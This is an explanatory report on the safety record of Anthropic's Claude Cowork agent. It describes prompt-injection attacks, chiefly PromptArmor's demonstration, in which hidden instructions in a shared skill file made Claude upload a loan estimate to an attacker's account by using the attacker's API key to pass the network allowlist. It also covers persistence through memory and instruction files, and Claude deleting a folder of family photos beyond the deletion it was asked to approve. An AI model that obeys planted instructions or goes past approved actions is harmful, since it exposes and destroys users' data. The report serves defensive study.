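Anthropic referred readers to a help page for details. A copy archived on 10 February contains the full advice, and at least some of it dates from launch week, because Willison and ITPro reported it then. On that page, Anthropic stated without qualification that Claude can "read, write, and permanently delete" files the user has given it access to.

The precautions do different work against the two dangers:

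| Precaution | If Claude makes a mistake | If an attacker plants instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive files out of reach | Protects only those files | Leaves less worth stealing |
| Give Claude a dedicated working folder | Limits the loss to that folder | Limits which local files the attacker can reach |
| Keep backups of important files | Lets the user restore them | Lets the user restore damaged files, but not take back stolen ones |
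| Watch for suspicious actions and stop the task | Helps if the user notices in time | Helps if the user notices in time and recognizes the signs |
| Use only trusted websites and extensions | Makes little difference | Removes some routes for an attack |

Backups are the only precaution here that can restore a lost file, but Anthropic left them out of the short list of tips near the top of the page. It mentioned them in half a sentence further down, under the heading "Protecting yourself from malicious attackers", where someone worried about an ordinary mistake might not look. The blogger thezvi gave the advice more prominence in *Claude Coworks* and added that the backup must be somewhere Claude can't reach.

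Anthropic listed only two safety measures of its own. It trained Claude by rewarding it for recognizing and refusing malicious instructions, and it used automated content classifiers to scan untrusted material and flag possible injections before they could affect Claude. Anthropic conceded that, even with both measures, the chance of an attack was "still non-zero".

Both measures are aimed at attackers, and neither would stop Claude from deleting the wrong folder because it misunderstood its user. The list did not include the virtual machine, which does limit honest mistakes, or any rule that Claude must ask before deleting something permanently. By November 2026, Anthropic had updated the page, and the list had six entries, including deletion protection.

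### Asking office workers to spot an attack

On its help page, Anthropic told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", a tip that drew more criticism than the others. Willison wrote on launch day that it was not fair to ask this of people who don't program.

A Hacker News commenter compared the tip to telling people not to click on suspicious links, and expected it to work just as badly. Another pointed to passkeys, which replace passwords and don't work on a fake copy of a website, so they protect even users who don't notice the fake. Anthropic had made the same kind of argument for the virtual machine. If office workers can't judge a shell command, it is hard to see why they would be better at recognizing an attack made up of commands.

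Anthropic suggested that users check whether Claude was opening files or websites they hadn't mentioned, and whether the task was growing beyond what they had requested. It also listed some warning signs, such as Claude suddenly changing the subject or asking for sensitive information.

These signs would reveal a clumsy attack. In the Hacker News discussion, Willison described a subtler one in which a planted instruction makes Claude report Germany's sales figures as 10% lower than they are. If Claude wrote the false figures into a spreadsheet, a user watching would see Claude editing a spreadsheet as requested.

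It was uncertain how often such attacks would succeed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Cowork feature brings Claude Code's agent capabilities to people who* reported that, in Anthropic's data, prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, more than 30% of the time when attackers had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 30% rate over ten attempts would mean about 3.5% for each one. A single planted document would then usually fail, but attackers can send out thousands. The figure is for the model alone, and Cowork's other defenses might catch some attacks that the model misses.

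The Decoder concluded that IT administrators should decide what Claude may access, rather than individual users who have never heard of prompt injection. That is sensible for a company, but Anthropic first offered Cowork to individual subscribers, many of whom presumably had no administrator.

Willison also credited Anthropic with giving honest warnings, since a company can filter out known attacks but cannot guarantee that nobody will find a new one. He liked that Cowork had a sandbox from the start, unlike his own setup, in which he habitually ran Claude Code with permission prompts turned off. He added that Claude's tool for reading web pages summarizes them first, partly to weaken any instructions they contain, a defense the help page did not mention.

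VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* calls the warnings "a notable display of transparency" and unusual for a product launch.

### Advertised jobs that conflict with the advice

Anthropic's announcement gives three example tasks for Cowork: sorting and renaming everything in a downloads folder, turning screenshots into a list of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. Two of these are hard to reconcile with the help page.

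A downloads folder usually mixes files from strangers with the kind of sensitive material that Anthropic told users to keep away from Claude. A user could move the sensitive files out first, but finding them means going through the folder, which is the chore they wanted Claude to do. The expenses job has a similar problem because receipts are financial documents, which the help page gives as an example of what to leave out.

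The third example is easier to reconcile because the user can copy the notes into a new folder and connect only that folder, leaving the originals where Cowork can't access them.

Researchers at PromptArmor, an AI security company, also objected that Anthropic had left it to users to avoid sensitive files "while simultaneously encouraging the use of Cowork to organize your Desktop", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). A Hacker News commenter noticed that the Desktop in Anthropic's launch video contained folders named Documents, Photos and Projects.

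In Anthropic's defense, it worded its warnings as advice. It asked users to "consider" a dedicated folder and to "be cautious" with sensitive files, so a person who connected Downloads after some thought was not breaking a rule. But most people will have seen the examples in the announcement, and far fewer will have opened the help page.

Early users gave Claude tasks like those in the examples. The reviewer in Tech Brew's *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I’m finally at inbox zero* (2026) had it sort an entire desktop, clear out a Gmail account with more than 10,000 messages, and collect receipts from email into an expenses spreadsheet. The reviewer gave Claude very detailed rules about which emails to keep, as Anthropic advised, and was pleased with all three results. Such experiences make the advice easy to ignore, because most people who ignore it will lose nothing. The notes to the Latent Space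 interview with Rieseberg, the engineer in charge of Cowork, list taxes and financial analysis among the tasks people were already using it for.

### Watching an agent that works alone

Anthropic told users to monitor Claude and stop it if something felt wrong, but it also advertised Cowork as a way to avoid watching and do something else in the meantime. Users could queue several tasks for Claude to work through in parallel, which the company said felt "much more like leaving messages for a coworker". In its January tutorial, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code, whose power Cowork was bringing to office work, could "keep going until the job is done".

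Anthropic wrote on its help page that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should look for unexpected patterns instead. Experienced programmers come to supervise Claude Code in much the same way after hundreds of sessions, but Cowork's users were advised to do so from the start.

The interface made the job harder. One early user, quoted by thezvi, found that Cowork displayed only labels such as "using bash" (a program that runs shell commands) unless the user clicked to see the command. Such labels are less intimidating for an office worker, but they don't show whether Claude is moving a file or deleting it. Anthropic's question about files the user hadn't mentioned doesn't help with tidying either, because someone who asks Claude to organize a folder hasn't named any of the files. Claude can therefore open all of them without appearing to overstep.

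Watching also helps only if the user steps in before the damage is done. At the speed of the downloads job described earlier, a user who looks away for five minutes may return to 600 changes.

Cowork was less independent in its first week than the advertising suggested. Tech Brew's reviewer met a permission pop-up at nearly every step and found this understandable but cumbersome. According to thezvi, another early user complained that Cowork asked for approval to open files too often. Anthropic told Axios that it intended Cowork to keep users in the loop so that they could steer it (*Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, 2026). Frequent pop-ups keep users nearby, but they also bring back the approval fatigue that the design was meant to avoid. Users who have approved many requests to open files may read a later request to delete them less carefully.

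### Responsibility for what Claude does

At the end of the help page, Anthropic told users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. It listed published content, messages, purchases, data that Claude reads or changes, and compliance with other websites' terms. By November, Anthropic had added scheduled tasks and computer use to the list.

This is roughly how people treat other tools when a mistake follows from a vague request. It is harder to apply to an attack. If a planted instruction makes Claude delete a folder, Claude is acting for the attacker, and arguably not on the user's behalf. Anthropic did not address that case.

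The clause also leaves open, for employers, who is responsible if an employee connects a shared folder and Claude damages a colleague's work. Later in January, Barry (2026) wrote in *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail* that companies still had to work out who was responsible when Cowork got things wrong.

On Hacker News, two commenters disagreed about whether warnings are enough to shift responsibility to the user. One argued that users are adults who may accept a risk, provided the company does not trick them. The other replied that a company should not profit from people who don't realize they are harming themselves. That objection applies more to the warning about prompt injection than to the one about deleted files. Anyone can understand that an agent might delete their files and decide to make a backup, but few office workers could have estimated the risk of prompt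 injection, for which Anthropic gave no figure.

### The case for releasing it early

Anthropic said it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people would use it for and how they thought it could be better. It also promised to look for further ways to make Cowork safer. The argument for early release has some support, because a company can't easily test for uses it hasn't thought of, and Anthropic discovered Claude Code's uses outside programming only after releasing it. Rieseberg told Latent Space that the people most impressed by Cowork usually admired something he hadn't expected it to do well.

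Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called Cowork "early and raw", according to VentureBeat. Rieseberg wrote on Hacker News that the early release was deliberate, that there was "much more to do", and that the documentation reflected this. The team had put it together in about a week and a half, though Rieseberg later stressed that many of the pieces already existed.

Anthropic also cited Claude Code's record, telling Axios that software engineers used the same architecture for production work and would not trust it if they constantly had to clean up after it. This is reasonable evidence that the agent is capable, but weaker evidence that office workers' files are safe, because engineers can usually restore a damaged file with Git.

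Anthropic could have used the preview to learn about its users without risking their only copies of files, by having Claude work on duplicates or preventing it from deleting anything permanently. Instead, it encouraged people "to try things you don't expect to work". A failed experiment in a connected folder can destroy a user's files rather than just waste a few minutes, as it would in a chat. The high price of the Max plan limited how many people took that risk, but only for the first four days. By then, PromptArmor had published a demonstration in which a document with hidden instructions made Cowork send a user's file to an attacker.

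## Hidden instructions in a file: the January 2026 demonstration and its repair

PromptArmor published its demonstration on 14 January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch. In it, a user asked Claude to analyze some property documents, and Claude sent one of them to an attacker. Claude did this without leaving the virtual machine or opening a folder the user had not connected.

### Why a model can take a document for an order

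Most programs keep data separate from commands. If a letter contains the sentence "Delete every file in this folder", Word only displays it. A language model such as Claude receives the user's request, Anthropic's standing instructions and the contents of any file it opens as one sequence of text, and uses all of it to decide what to do next.

Labels in that sequence mark which parts came from the user and which from a file. Developers train the model to obey the user and to treat a file as material to work on. Training makes this behavior likely, but it cannot rule out that the model will follow instructions in a file. Anthropic's engineers say that defenses of this kind shape what an agent "tends to do".

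Claude can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because users often want it to follow some of them. Someone may ask Claude to fill in a form according to the guidance at the top, or to use a skill, which is a file of instructions. Claude has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can disguise harmful instructions as ones the user would want followed.

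### How Claude sent out a loan estimate

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who has connected Cowork to a folder of confidential appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploads a document that appears to be a real estate analysis skill of the kind people share on online forums. The document also contains instructions that a human reader wouldn't see.

When the user asked Claude to analyze the folder with this skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker could then ask Claude about the document, which contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

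Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this. Anthropic had promised that Claude would ask before "significant" actions, and most people would count sending a loan estimate to a stranger as one. If the promise relied on Claude's own judgment, it offered little protection here, because the attacker had already misled Claude.

A user watching the screen could have expanded a block labeled "Running command" and read the request. It went to Anthropic's own address, so the user could have recognized the theft only by knowing that the access key it contained belonged to someone else. Willison thought it unfair to expect non-programmers to notice this kind of "suspicious action."

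PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* calls Anthropic's weakest model. PromptArmor also tested the stronger Opus 4.5 in a different scenario, in which a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide and Claude sent customer records to the attacker. PromptArmor gave no success rates, so the tests show that both models were vulnerable but not how often such attacks succeed. The company staged both attacks and did not report any real victims.

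PromptArmor points out that the instructions could come from a web page or through a connector, as well as from an uploaded document. A connector lets Claude read from or act in another service, such as email.

### The earlier report from October 2025

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a prepared document made Claude save the user's last conversation as a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. By his reading of Anthropic's documentation, an attacker could take up to 30 MB at once. The attack worked on his first try, but Claude then kept refusing it until he found another version that worked.

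Rehberger reported the weakness to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed, writing: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one.

Cowork launched 79 days after the first report, and the weakness was still there. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) traces it to Claude Code, but Rehberger's own post is about the tool that runs code on claude.ai. That tool cannot access the files on a user's computer. An attacker there could steal conversations and uploaded files, while in Cowork the same weakness exposed everything in a connected folder.

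### What the allowlist approved

According to *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026), the network allowlist was meant to help prevent this kind of theft. Anthropic's servers had to be on it because the agent in the virtual machine sent the conversation to the Claude model through them. The proxy checked each request's destination, found an approved address and let the request through.

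But every program that uses Anthropic's models can contact the same address, and the access key in a request determines which account the request applies to. The proxy did not check the key, so when Anthropic approved the address for Claude, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic's engineers write that they now think of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which lets a program do anything possible at that address. They had previously thought of the list as a filter for destinations. The warning to Claude Code users about approving github.com rests on the same reasoning. An attacker can open a GitHub account, so a program allowed to download code from the site can also send stolen data there.

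Rehberger thought it quite possible that other addresses on claude.ai's default list would allow similar attacks, though he did not demonstrate one. The list consisted mainly of services that supply software packages.

Anthropic had built the failed proxy itself, while the third-party software, including the programs that run the virtual machine, worked as intended. The engineers therefore advise other companies to be wary of custom components. They also warn that this type of theft is hard to find afterwards, because the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

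### The repair and its date

Anthropic's repair adds a check on the credential. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session's own temporary token:

| Request from the virtual machine | Credential | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the conversation to the Claude model | The session's token | Passes | Passes |
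| Upload a file to the attacker's account | The attacker's key | Passes | Blocked |
| Contact a website that is not on the allowlist | Any | Blocked | Blocked |

The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which could have opened another way around the allowlist.

Anthropic placed the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. A stolen file that arrives with the attacker's key looks the same as a file the attacker uploaded. Rehberger had recommended the same principle in October, suggesting that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

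Anthropic has not given a date for the repair, and its *Release notes* for 2026 do not mention it. On 16 January, Apostol reported that the company was planning to update the virtual machine, and in May Anthropic's engineers described the repair as finished. The only narrower date comes from Rentier Digital's blog post *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, whose March update puts the change in mid-February. This is plausible but unconfirmed, as the blog cites no source for it and elsewhere wrongly dates Cowork's launch to January 2025. If it is right, the vulnerability stayed open for about a month, during which Anthropic extended Cowork to Pro subscribers, companies and Windows users.

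Rentier Digital fairly calls the repair partial. It blocks one route for stolen data but does not stop Claude from following a planted instruction, and other routes remain. Anthropic notes on its November 2026 help page that the network limits do not apply to connectors or to Claude's tools for searching and fetching web pages. The fetching tool is harder to misuse because it can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. A connector that can send email is a more obvious route for stolen data.

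Anthropic has also begun to address how the attack got in. According to its release notes, Enterprise customers have been able to turn on a scanner since 6 August 2026 that checks third-party skills and plugins for malicious content. The scanner might catch a malicious skill like PromptArmor's, but the announcement did not include individual subscribers or mention ordinary documents.

### How often an attack gets past the model

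In May 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.7, released the month before. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to earlier failures, they succeeded in 5–6% of cases.

Small risks add up over many attempts. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 0.1% and to a slightly lower rate:

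| Attempts | If each succeeds 0.1% of the time | If each succeeds 0.057% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |

The measured 5–6% is lower than the 9.5% in the middle column, which is odd for attackers who learn from their failures. Rounding may be the reason, because a rate of 0.057% rounds to 0.1% but leads to 5.5% after 100 attempts. Or the attempts may not have been independent. If Claude has resisted 50 attacks on a task, it will probably resist the next 50. In that case, the last row overstates the risk.

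Opus 4.7 still looks much more resistant than Opus 4.5. Attackers who had ten attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 30% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two models may come from different tests.

Attackers can also target many people at once. At a 0.1% success rate, a document that 10,000 people give to Claude would succeed about ten times. An attacker with an Anthropic account can test many documents on Claude and send only the one that works best, which may succeed far more often than a benchmark's average. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by having it summarize a web page. Anthropic replied that the behavior was working as designed.

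Anthropic saw an even higher rate in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code and asked them to run it. The prompt contained routine setup steps and, among them, an instruction to read a file of login keys and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had entered the prompt, so Claude had no sign that the request came from anyone else, and training it to distrust documents would not have helped.

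Cowork's original design would probably have stopped this attack at two points. The keys were in a hidden folder in the employee's home directory, which the virtual machine could not access unless the user had connected it, and the proxy would have blocked traffic to any outside address not on the allowlist. Anthropic's engineers likewise conclude that only limits on files and network traffic work against such an attack.

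Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it describes, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic ran its tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so Cowork's scanning of untrusted content might stop some attacks that succeed against the model alone.

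### What an attacker could do with write access

PromptArmor's attack needed only permission to read files and a way to send them out. With write access, a planted instruction can also harm the user without sending anything. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice for Claude to replace a supplier's bank details in the user's payment spreadsheet. Neither the allowlist nor its repair would prevent this, because the change happens entirely within the connected folder.

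Apostol quotes Gal Moyal of Noma Security, who said the risks of Cowork include removing or altering data and sending emails in the user's name. These risks follow from the access users give Claude, but neither Moyal nor PromptArmor demonstrated them. By November 2026, Cowork asked users before permanently deleting files, so an attacker would have found it easier to change a figure unnoticed than to erase a folder.

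PromptArmor came closer to demonstrating a lesser harm, which was cutting a conversation short. When Claude read a file whose contents did not match its type, every later message in that conversation produced an error. The researchers saw this error and thought an injection could cause it by making Claude create and then read such a file, but they did not trigger it that way.

An attacker could also have Claude write instructions into a file that a later session would read. Even if the user deleted the original document, a meeting note that Claude edited might still contain its instructions. Anthropic's engineers list this among the risks they expect to grow. Besides connected folders, they name Claude's memory, the saved state of scheduled tasks, and CLAUDE.md files, in which programmers keep standing instructions for Claude Code. An injection in any of these takes effect again each time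 the agent starts.

Cowork gained more such places in 2026, when it added scheduled tasks in February and a memory shared with chat in August. Users can read, edit and delete each memory in the settings, but checking several hundred documents for a sentence that doesn't belong is much harder.

Attackers appear to have tried to plant instructions in files, though not through Cowork. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported malware on a customer's computer that tried to use an instruction file in the Downloads folder. Visiting a website can be enough for the site to put such a file there. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, automatically follow instruction files in a folder they open, and Forever Security showed that the attack worked on both. The company sells security software, so it benefits from such findings, but malware found on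 a customer's computer is stronger evidence than a staged demonstration.

It is unknown whether Cowork would have followed the instructions in that file. Its first version ran a copy of Claude Code, and Anthropic advertised sorting a downloads folder as one of its jobs, so this is worth testing. No one in these reports has shown an injection that made Cowork write instructions for its own later sessions. A user who finds a malicious document should still check every file Claude changed after reading it, because deleting the document alone may not remove the instructions.

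## The deleted photos of February 2026 and the protection against deletion

In early February 2026, Nick Davidov, a co-founder of the venture capital firm DVC, reported on X that Cowork had deleted the photos his wife had taken over 15 years. He described a mistake Claude made while tidying a desktop, not an attack. Anthropic uses the same task as a worked example for new users.

### What Davidov reported

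Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, which translates much of his thread, Claude asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. The request was reasonable because Word and Excel create such files while a document is open and sometimes leave them behind. In its next message, Claude in effect admitted a mistake.

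Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude wrote that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder" and deleted the existing "photos" folder with its contents. Davidov said these included pictures of the couple's children, friends' weddings and travels.

Davidov could not find another copy of the photos. They were not in the Trash, because Claude had deleted them with a terminal command, and iCloud had already synced the new arrangement of files. His wife had no backup in Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, and recovery software found nothing on the disk. He then called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to the deleted files that iCloud keeps for 30 days. Bennett (2026) reported in *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* that Davidov recovered almost 27,000 files.

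This account is based entirely on Davidov's posts and screenshots, which the news articles retell without a session log or a comment from Anthropic. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the event to 7 February, presents it as an allegation and links to only one news report, NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. NDTV puts the loss at over 15,000 photos. The higher number of recovered files could include other files from the desktop, but nobody has explained the difference. NDTV also wrote that Time Machine "failed", but Davidov said, "She didn't have Time Machine."

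The account is credible because the details fit how `rm` and iCloud work. Davidov was also not opposed to AI agents. According to dev.ua, he had told Business Insider the previous autumn that his fund had replaced analysts with them.

It is hard to tell from individual reports how common such losses were, because people are more likely to write about a disaster than about an uneventful cleanup. Brian Madden, a technology executive at Citrix who had tested Cowork for several weeks, told Barry in January that "files get destroyed", but the article gives no number or cause. The newsletter post *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files* concluded that Cowork did such jobs "mostly non-destructively".

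### How a renaming job can delete a folder

Davidov wrote that Claude deleted the photos while trying to rename something. The quoted part of Claude's explanation does not show why its script treated a full folder as empty.

One possible cause is the difference between capital and small letters. On a Mac's standard disk format, "Photos" and "photos" are the same folder. On Linux, which Cowork's virtual machine ran, they are normally two. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude sorts pictures from the desktop into a folder named "Photos". If a desktop already has a folder named "photos", a script could go wrong like this:

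1. It runs `mkdir -p Photos` to make a new folder. The Mac treats the existing `photos` as a match, so the command creates nothing and reports no error.
2. It moves loose pictures into `Photos`, which puts them in the old folder.
3. It runs `rm -rf photos` to remove what it assumes is an empty leftover, and deletes both the old pictures and the new ones.

Nobody has confirmed that this happened to Davidov. Whatever the cause, the photos would have survived if Claude's script had used `rmdir` on the folder Claude took for empty. `rmdir` removes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise stops with an error.

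### An approval for some files and a deletion of others

Cowork apparently stayed within the folder limit. Davidov had given it access to his wife's desktop, and he reported no damage elsewhere. However, the limit does not protect files inside a connected folder, which is where the photos were.

Davidov had also given permission to delete files, but only temporary Office files. His account fits two explanations of how other files could still have been deleted. If the request was a software prompt, his approval may have unlocked deletion in general. If Claude simply asked in the conversation, perhaps no software enforced his answer.

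Anthropic later wrote, on its November 2026 help page, that the user must select "Allow" before Claude can "perform deletion tasks". A similar question is whether this permission covers only the files Claude asked to delete or every deletion for the rest of the task. If a user allows Claude to delete 12 temporary files, a later `rm -rf photos` should fail or bring up another prompt under the narrower permission, but it will run under the broader one. Because Anthropic does not specify which applies, it is safer for users to assume the broader permission.

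A second prompt might not have saved the photos either. If Claude believed the folder was empty, it would probably have asked to remove an empty folder, and most people would agree to that. A better prompt would show the app's own count of the files in the folder. Seeing thousands of files in an "empty" folder, Davidov could have recognized the mistake even if he had never seen `rm` before.

Cowork could also move files to the Trash by default and delete them permanently only when the user asks. The user could then reverse a mistaken deletion in a minute, even if Claude had badly misread the folder.

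### When the protections appeared

Anthropic may have added deletion protection before Davidov's loss, rather than because of it. By 15 February, a question-and-answer page by Zilliz, a database company, described a permission prompt before permanent deletion. The page appears to date from 24 January, two weeks before the photos disappeared, although Zilliz may have changed the text before 15 February.

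| Date in 2026 | Evidence about deletion |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Davidov's account, in which Claude asks before deleting temporary files |
| 10 February | Anthropic's help page lists its safety measures, without a deletion prompt |
| 15 February | Zilliz describes a prompt before permanent deletion |
| 27 May | Anthropic's engineers describe a way to mount folders without deletion |
| 8 November | Anthropic's help page promises a prompt "in any mode" |
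| 24 November | Anthropic's help page promises a prompt "by default" |

The prompt may therefore have existed when Claude deleted the photos. Zilliz's page is weak evidence because Zilliz does not make Cowork, but the permission request in Davidov's story also suggests that the prompt existed. Anthropic's page did not list the prompt on 10 February, but that does not prove that Cowork lacked it, since the list also omitted the virtual machine.

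On 8 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude "always asks before permanently deleting files, in any mode". By 24 November, it had narrowed this promise by replacing "always" with "by default" and adding that the protection does not cover computer use. "By default" usually means that someone can change a setting, but Anthropic's page does not describe one for deletion.

The date the mount modes were introduced is even less clear. Anthropic's engineers described them in a May article without giving a starting date or mentioning Davidov. The modes could have existed since launch or been added at any time in the following four months.

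### Folders that Claude can read but not change

Two of the three mount modes, read-only and read-write without deletion, limit an agent more reliably than a prompt does, because they work even when the user isn't paying attention or Claude misunderstands the files.

A read-only folder suits files that Claude needs to read but not change. A lawyer could connect a folder of signed contracts as read-only and an empty folder as read-write, then ask Claude to save summaries of the contracts in the second folder. Claude could still summarize a contract incorrectly, but it could not alter the contract itself.

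Companies can make folders read-only in at least one version of the desktop app, the one for companies that use Claude through a third-party provider. Anthropic's administrator documentation from 22 November gives the example of a personal work folder and a shared reference folder marked `"mode": "ro"`, for "read-only". The setting does not restrict Claude Code in the same way. Anthropic warns that if an administrator marks the user's home folder as read-only, Claude can't change it in Cowork but can still change it in a Claude Code session started from the same app.

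Anthropic's two November help pages for ordinary users do not explain how to choose a mode, so someone without an administrator may have to connect a copy of the folder instead.

Read-only access is no use for tidying a desktop, because Claude has to move files. The mode without deletion seems suited to such jobs, but how it works depends on what Cowork counts as a deletion. Moving a file removes its name from the original folder, so a strict rule against removing names would stop Claude from sorting anything. A looser rule that blocks only `rm` would let Claude overwrite a file by moving another onto it.

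Saving creates the same difficulty. Many programs save a document by writing a new file and giving it the old one's name, so that a crash during the save does not damage the document. The operating system then discards the old file. Blocking every such replacement would stop some programs from saving, but allowing them also lets a program replace a good document with a bad one. Anthropic has not published which operations this mode blocks.

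The rule also had to cover both shell commands and the app's file tools, since either could reach the user's files. A mount mode restricts what shell commands in the virtual machine can do to a folder. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the file tools worked outside the virtual machine under a separate permission system, so Anthropic would have needed a matching rule for them.

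### A spreadsheet ruined without a deletion

A user can lose a file's contents even if the file isn't deleted. The November help pages describe no specific safeguard against overwriting, bad edits or wrong moves. Anthropic advises users to approve actions manually when a mistake would be hard to undo, but this works only if the user can spot the mistake before approving it.

Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, keeps a spreadsheet of what her clients owe her and asks Claude to put it in alphabetical order. Claude writes a script that sorts the column of names but leaves the column of amounts as it was:

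| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okafor, €1,200 | Adams, €1,200 |
| 2 | Adams, €90 | Lindqvist, €90 |
| 3 | Lindqvist, €640 | Okafor, €640 |
| Total | €1,930 | €1,930 |

The amount listed for every client is now wrong. The names are in order, as Ana requested, and the total is still correct, so she won't notice the error at a glance. She may discover it only when Adams receives a bill for €1,200.

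None of the protections against deletion helps her. The spreadsheet is in a folder she connected, so the folder limit allows the change. Claude has not deleted a file, so no deletion prompt appears, and Claude could still edit the spreadsheet if the folder were mounted without deletion permission. If Cowork asks her to approve the edit, she will probably agree, since she requested it. A read-only folder would have kept the original safe, but Claude would have had to save the sorted list elsewhere.

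Scripts can also lose data that the user didn't ask to change. If a script loads one sheet of Ana's five-sheet workbook as a plain table and saves it under the workbook's name, the other four sheets may disappear. Formulas can turn into fixed numbers in the same way. The workbook still opens normally, and Ana might not look at the other sheets for weeks.

*Claude Performs Unauthorized File Operations, User Project Data Overwritten* (2025), a report from before Cowork's release, describes a user who asked Claude to analyze and document a software project. Claude could not find the folder because the user had given a Windows path and Claude was apparently working in Linux. It then extracted a zip archive with the same name, and the archive's older files overwrote the current ones. The report is secondhand and does not name the user, so it deserves caution, but overwriting files this way is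 an ordinary mistake. Analyzing a project should not require changing it, and read-only access would have prevented the loss.

Shanea Leven, head of the AI company Empromptu, told Barry that agents create a new kind of failure, in which "the system quietly changed reality". She considered this much harder to detect and undo than a wrong answer. Davidov learned of his loss within minutes because Claude told him, but Claude could not have told Ana about the wrong bills unless it had noticed its own mistake.

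### What backups and version history add

The iCloud feature that saved Davidov's photos would not have helped Ana, because it keeps only deleted files, and her spreadsheet still exists with the wrong amounts in it. She needs an earlier version of it, from a backup or from a version history, which some cloud storage services keep by saving the previous state of a file each time it changes.

| | Davidov's photos | Ana's spreadsheet |
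|---|---|---|
| Trash | Empty, because `rm` bypasses it | Empty, because nobody deleted the file |
| iCloud's deleted files | Recoverable for 30 days | No help |
| Version history | Recoverable if the service keeps deleted files | Recoverable if the service still has the old version |
| Separate backup made before the job | Recoverable | Recoverable |

Davidov was lucky that his wife's photos were in a folder that iCloud synced and that he started looking for them at once. If the date in the AI Incident Database is right, the 30 days would have run out around 9 March. A user who connects a folder outside iCloud Drive can't recover deleted files this way.

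Fixing an error that nobody notices right away requires older copies. If Ana's backup program runs every night and keeps only the latest copy, it will replace the good spreadsheet with the bad one within a day. If it keeps copies for three months, she can compare versions and find out when the amounts changed. When she restores an older version, she will still have to re-enter any correct changes she made after the job.

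A later case supports the advice to keep backups out of Claude's reach. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reported that a law professor recovered files in November only because Claude could not touch Dropbox's version history.

Zilliz recommends running Cowork on a copy of the folder and keeping the original unchanged. It also suggests giving Claude instructions such as "Never overwrite originals" and asking it to move unwanted files to a quarantine folder instead of deleting them. These instructions reduce the chance of a mistake, but Claude can misapply them, as it can any other request. With a copy, Ana could open the original beside Claude's sorted list, compare the amounts for a few clients, and replace her spreadsheet only once they match.

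## Automatic review in place of step-by-step approval

In March 2026, about six weeks after Davidov's loss, Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code, where an automated check reviews the agent's actions before they run, instead of the user. Anthropic later added a version to Cowork, and by November it was making auto mode the default in both products on most plans.

### Between constant prompts and none

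Until then, programmers who wanted to run long Claude Code jobs unattended had to turn off its permission prompts. The sandbox was safer, but users had to configure it for each new capability, and jobs that needed the network or the rest of the computer didn't work in it. Anthropic called auto mode "a middle path" in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), but still advised programmers to use it in isolated environments.

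Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists accidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a remote repository. Another tried to restructure a live database. In each case Claude was trying to help but did more than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior. The engineers tuned the check to catch both this behavior and honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The deletion of Davidov's photos looks like one of those honest mistakes.

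### What the second model reviews

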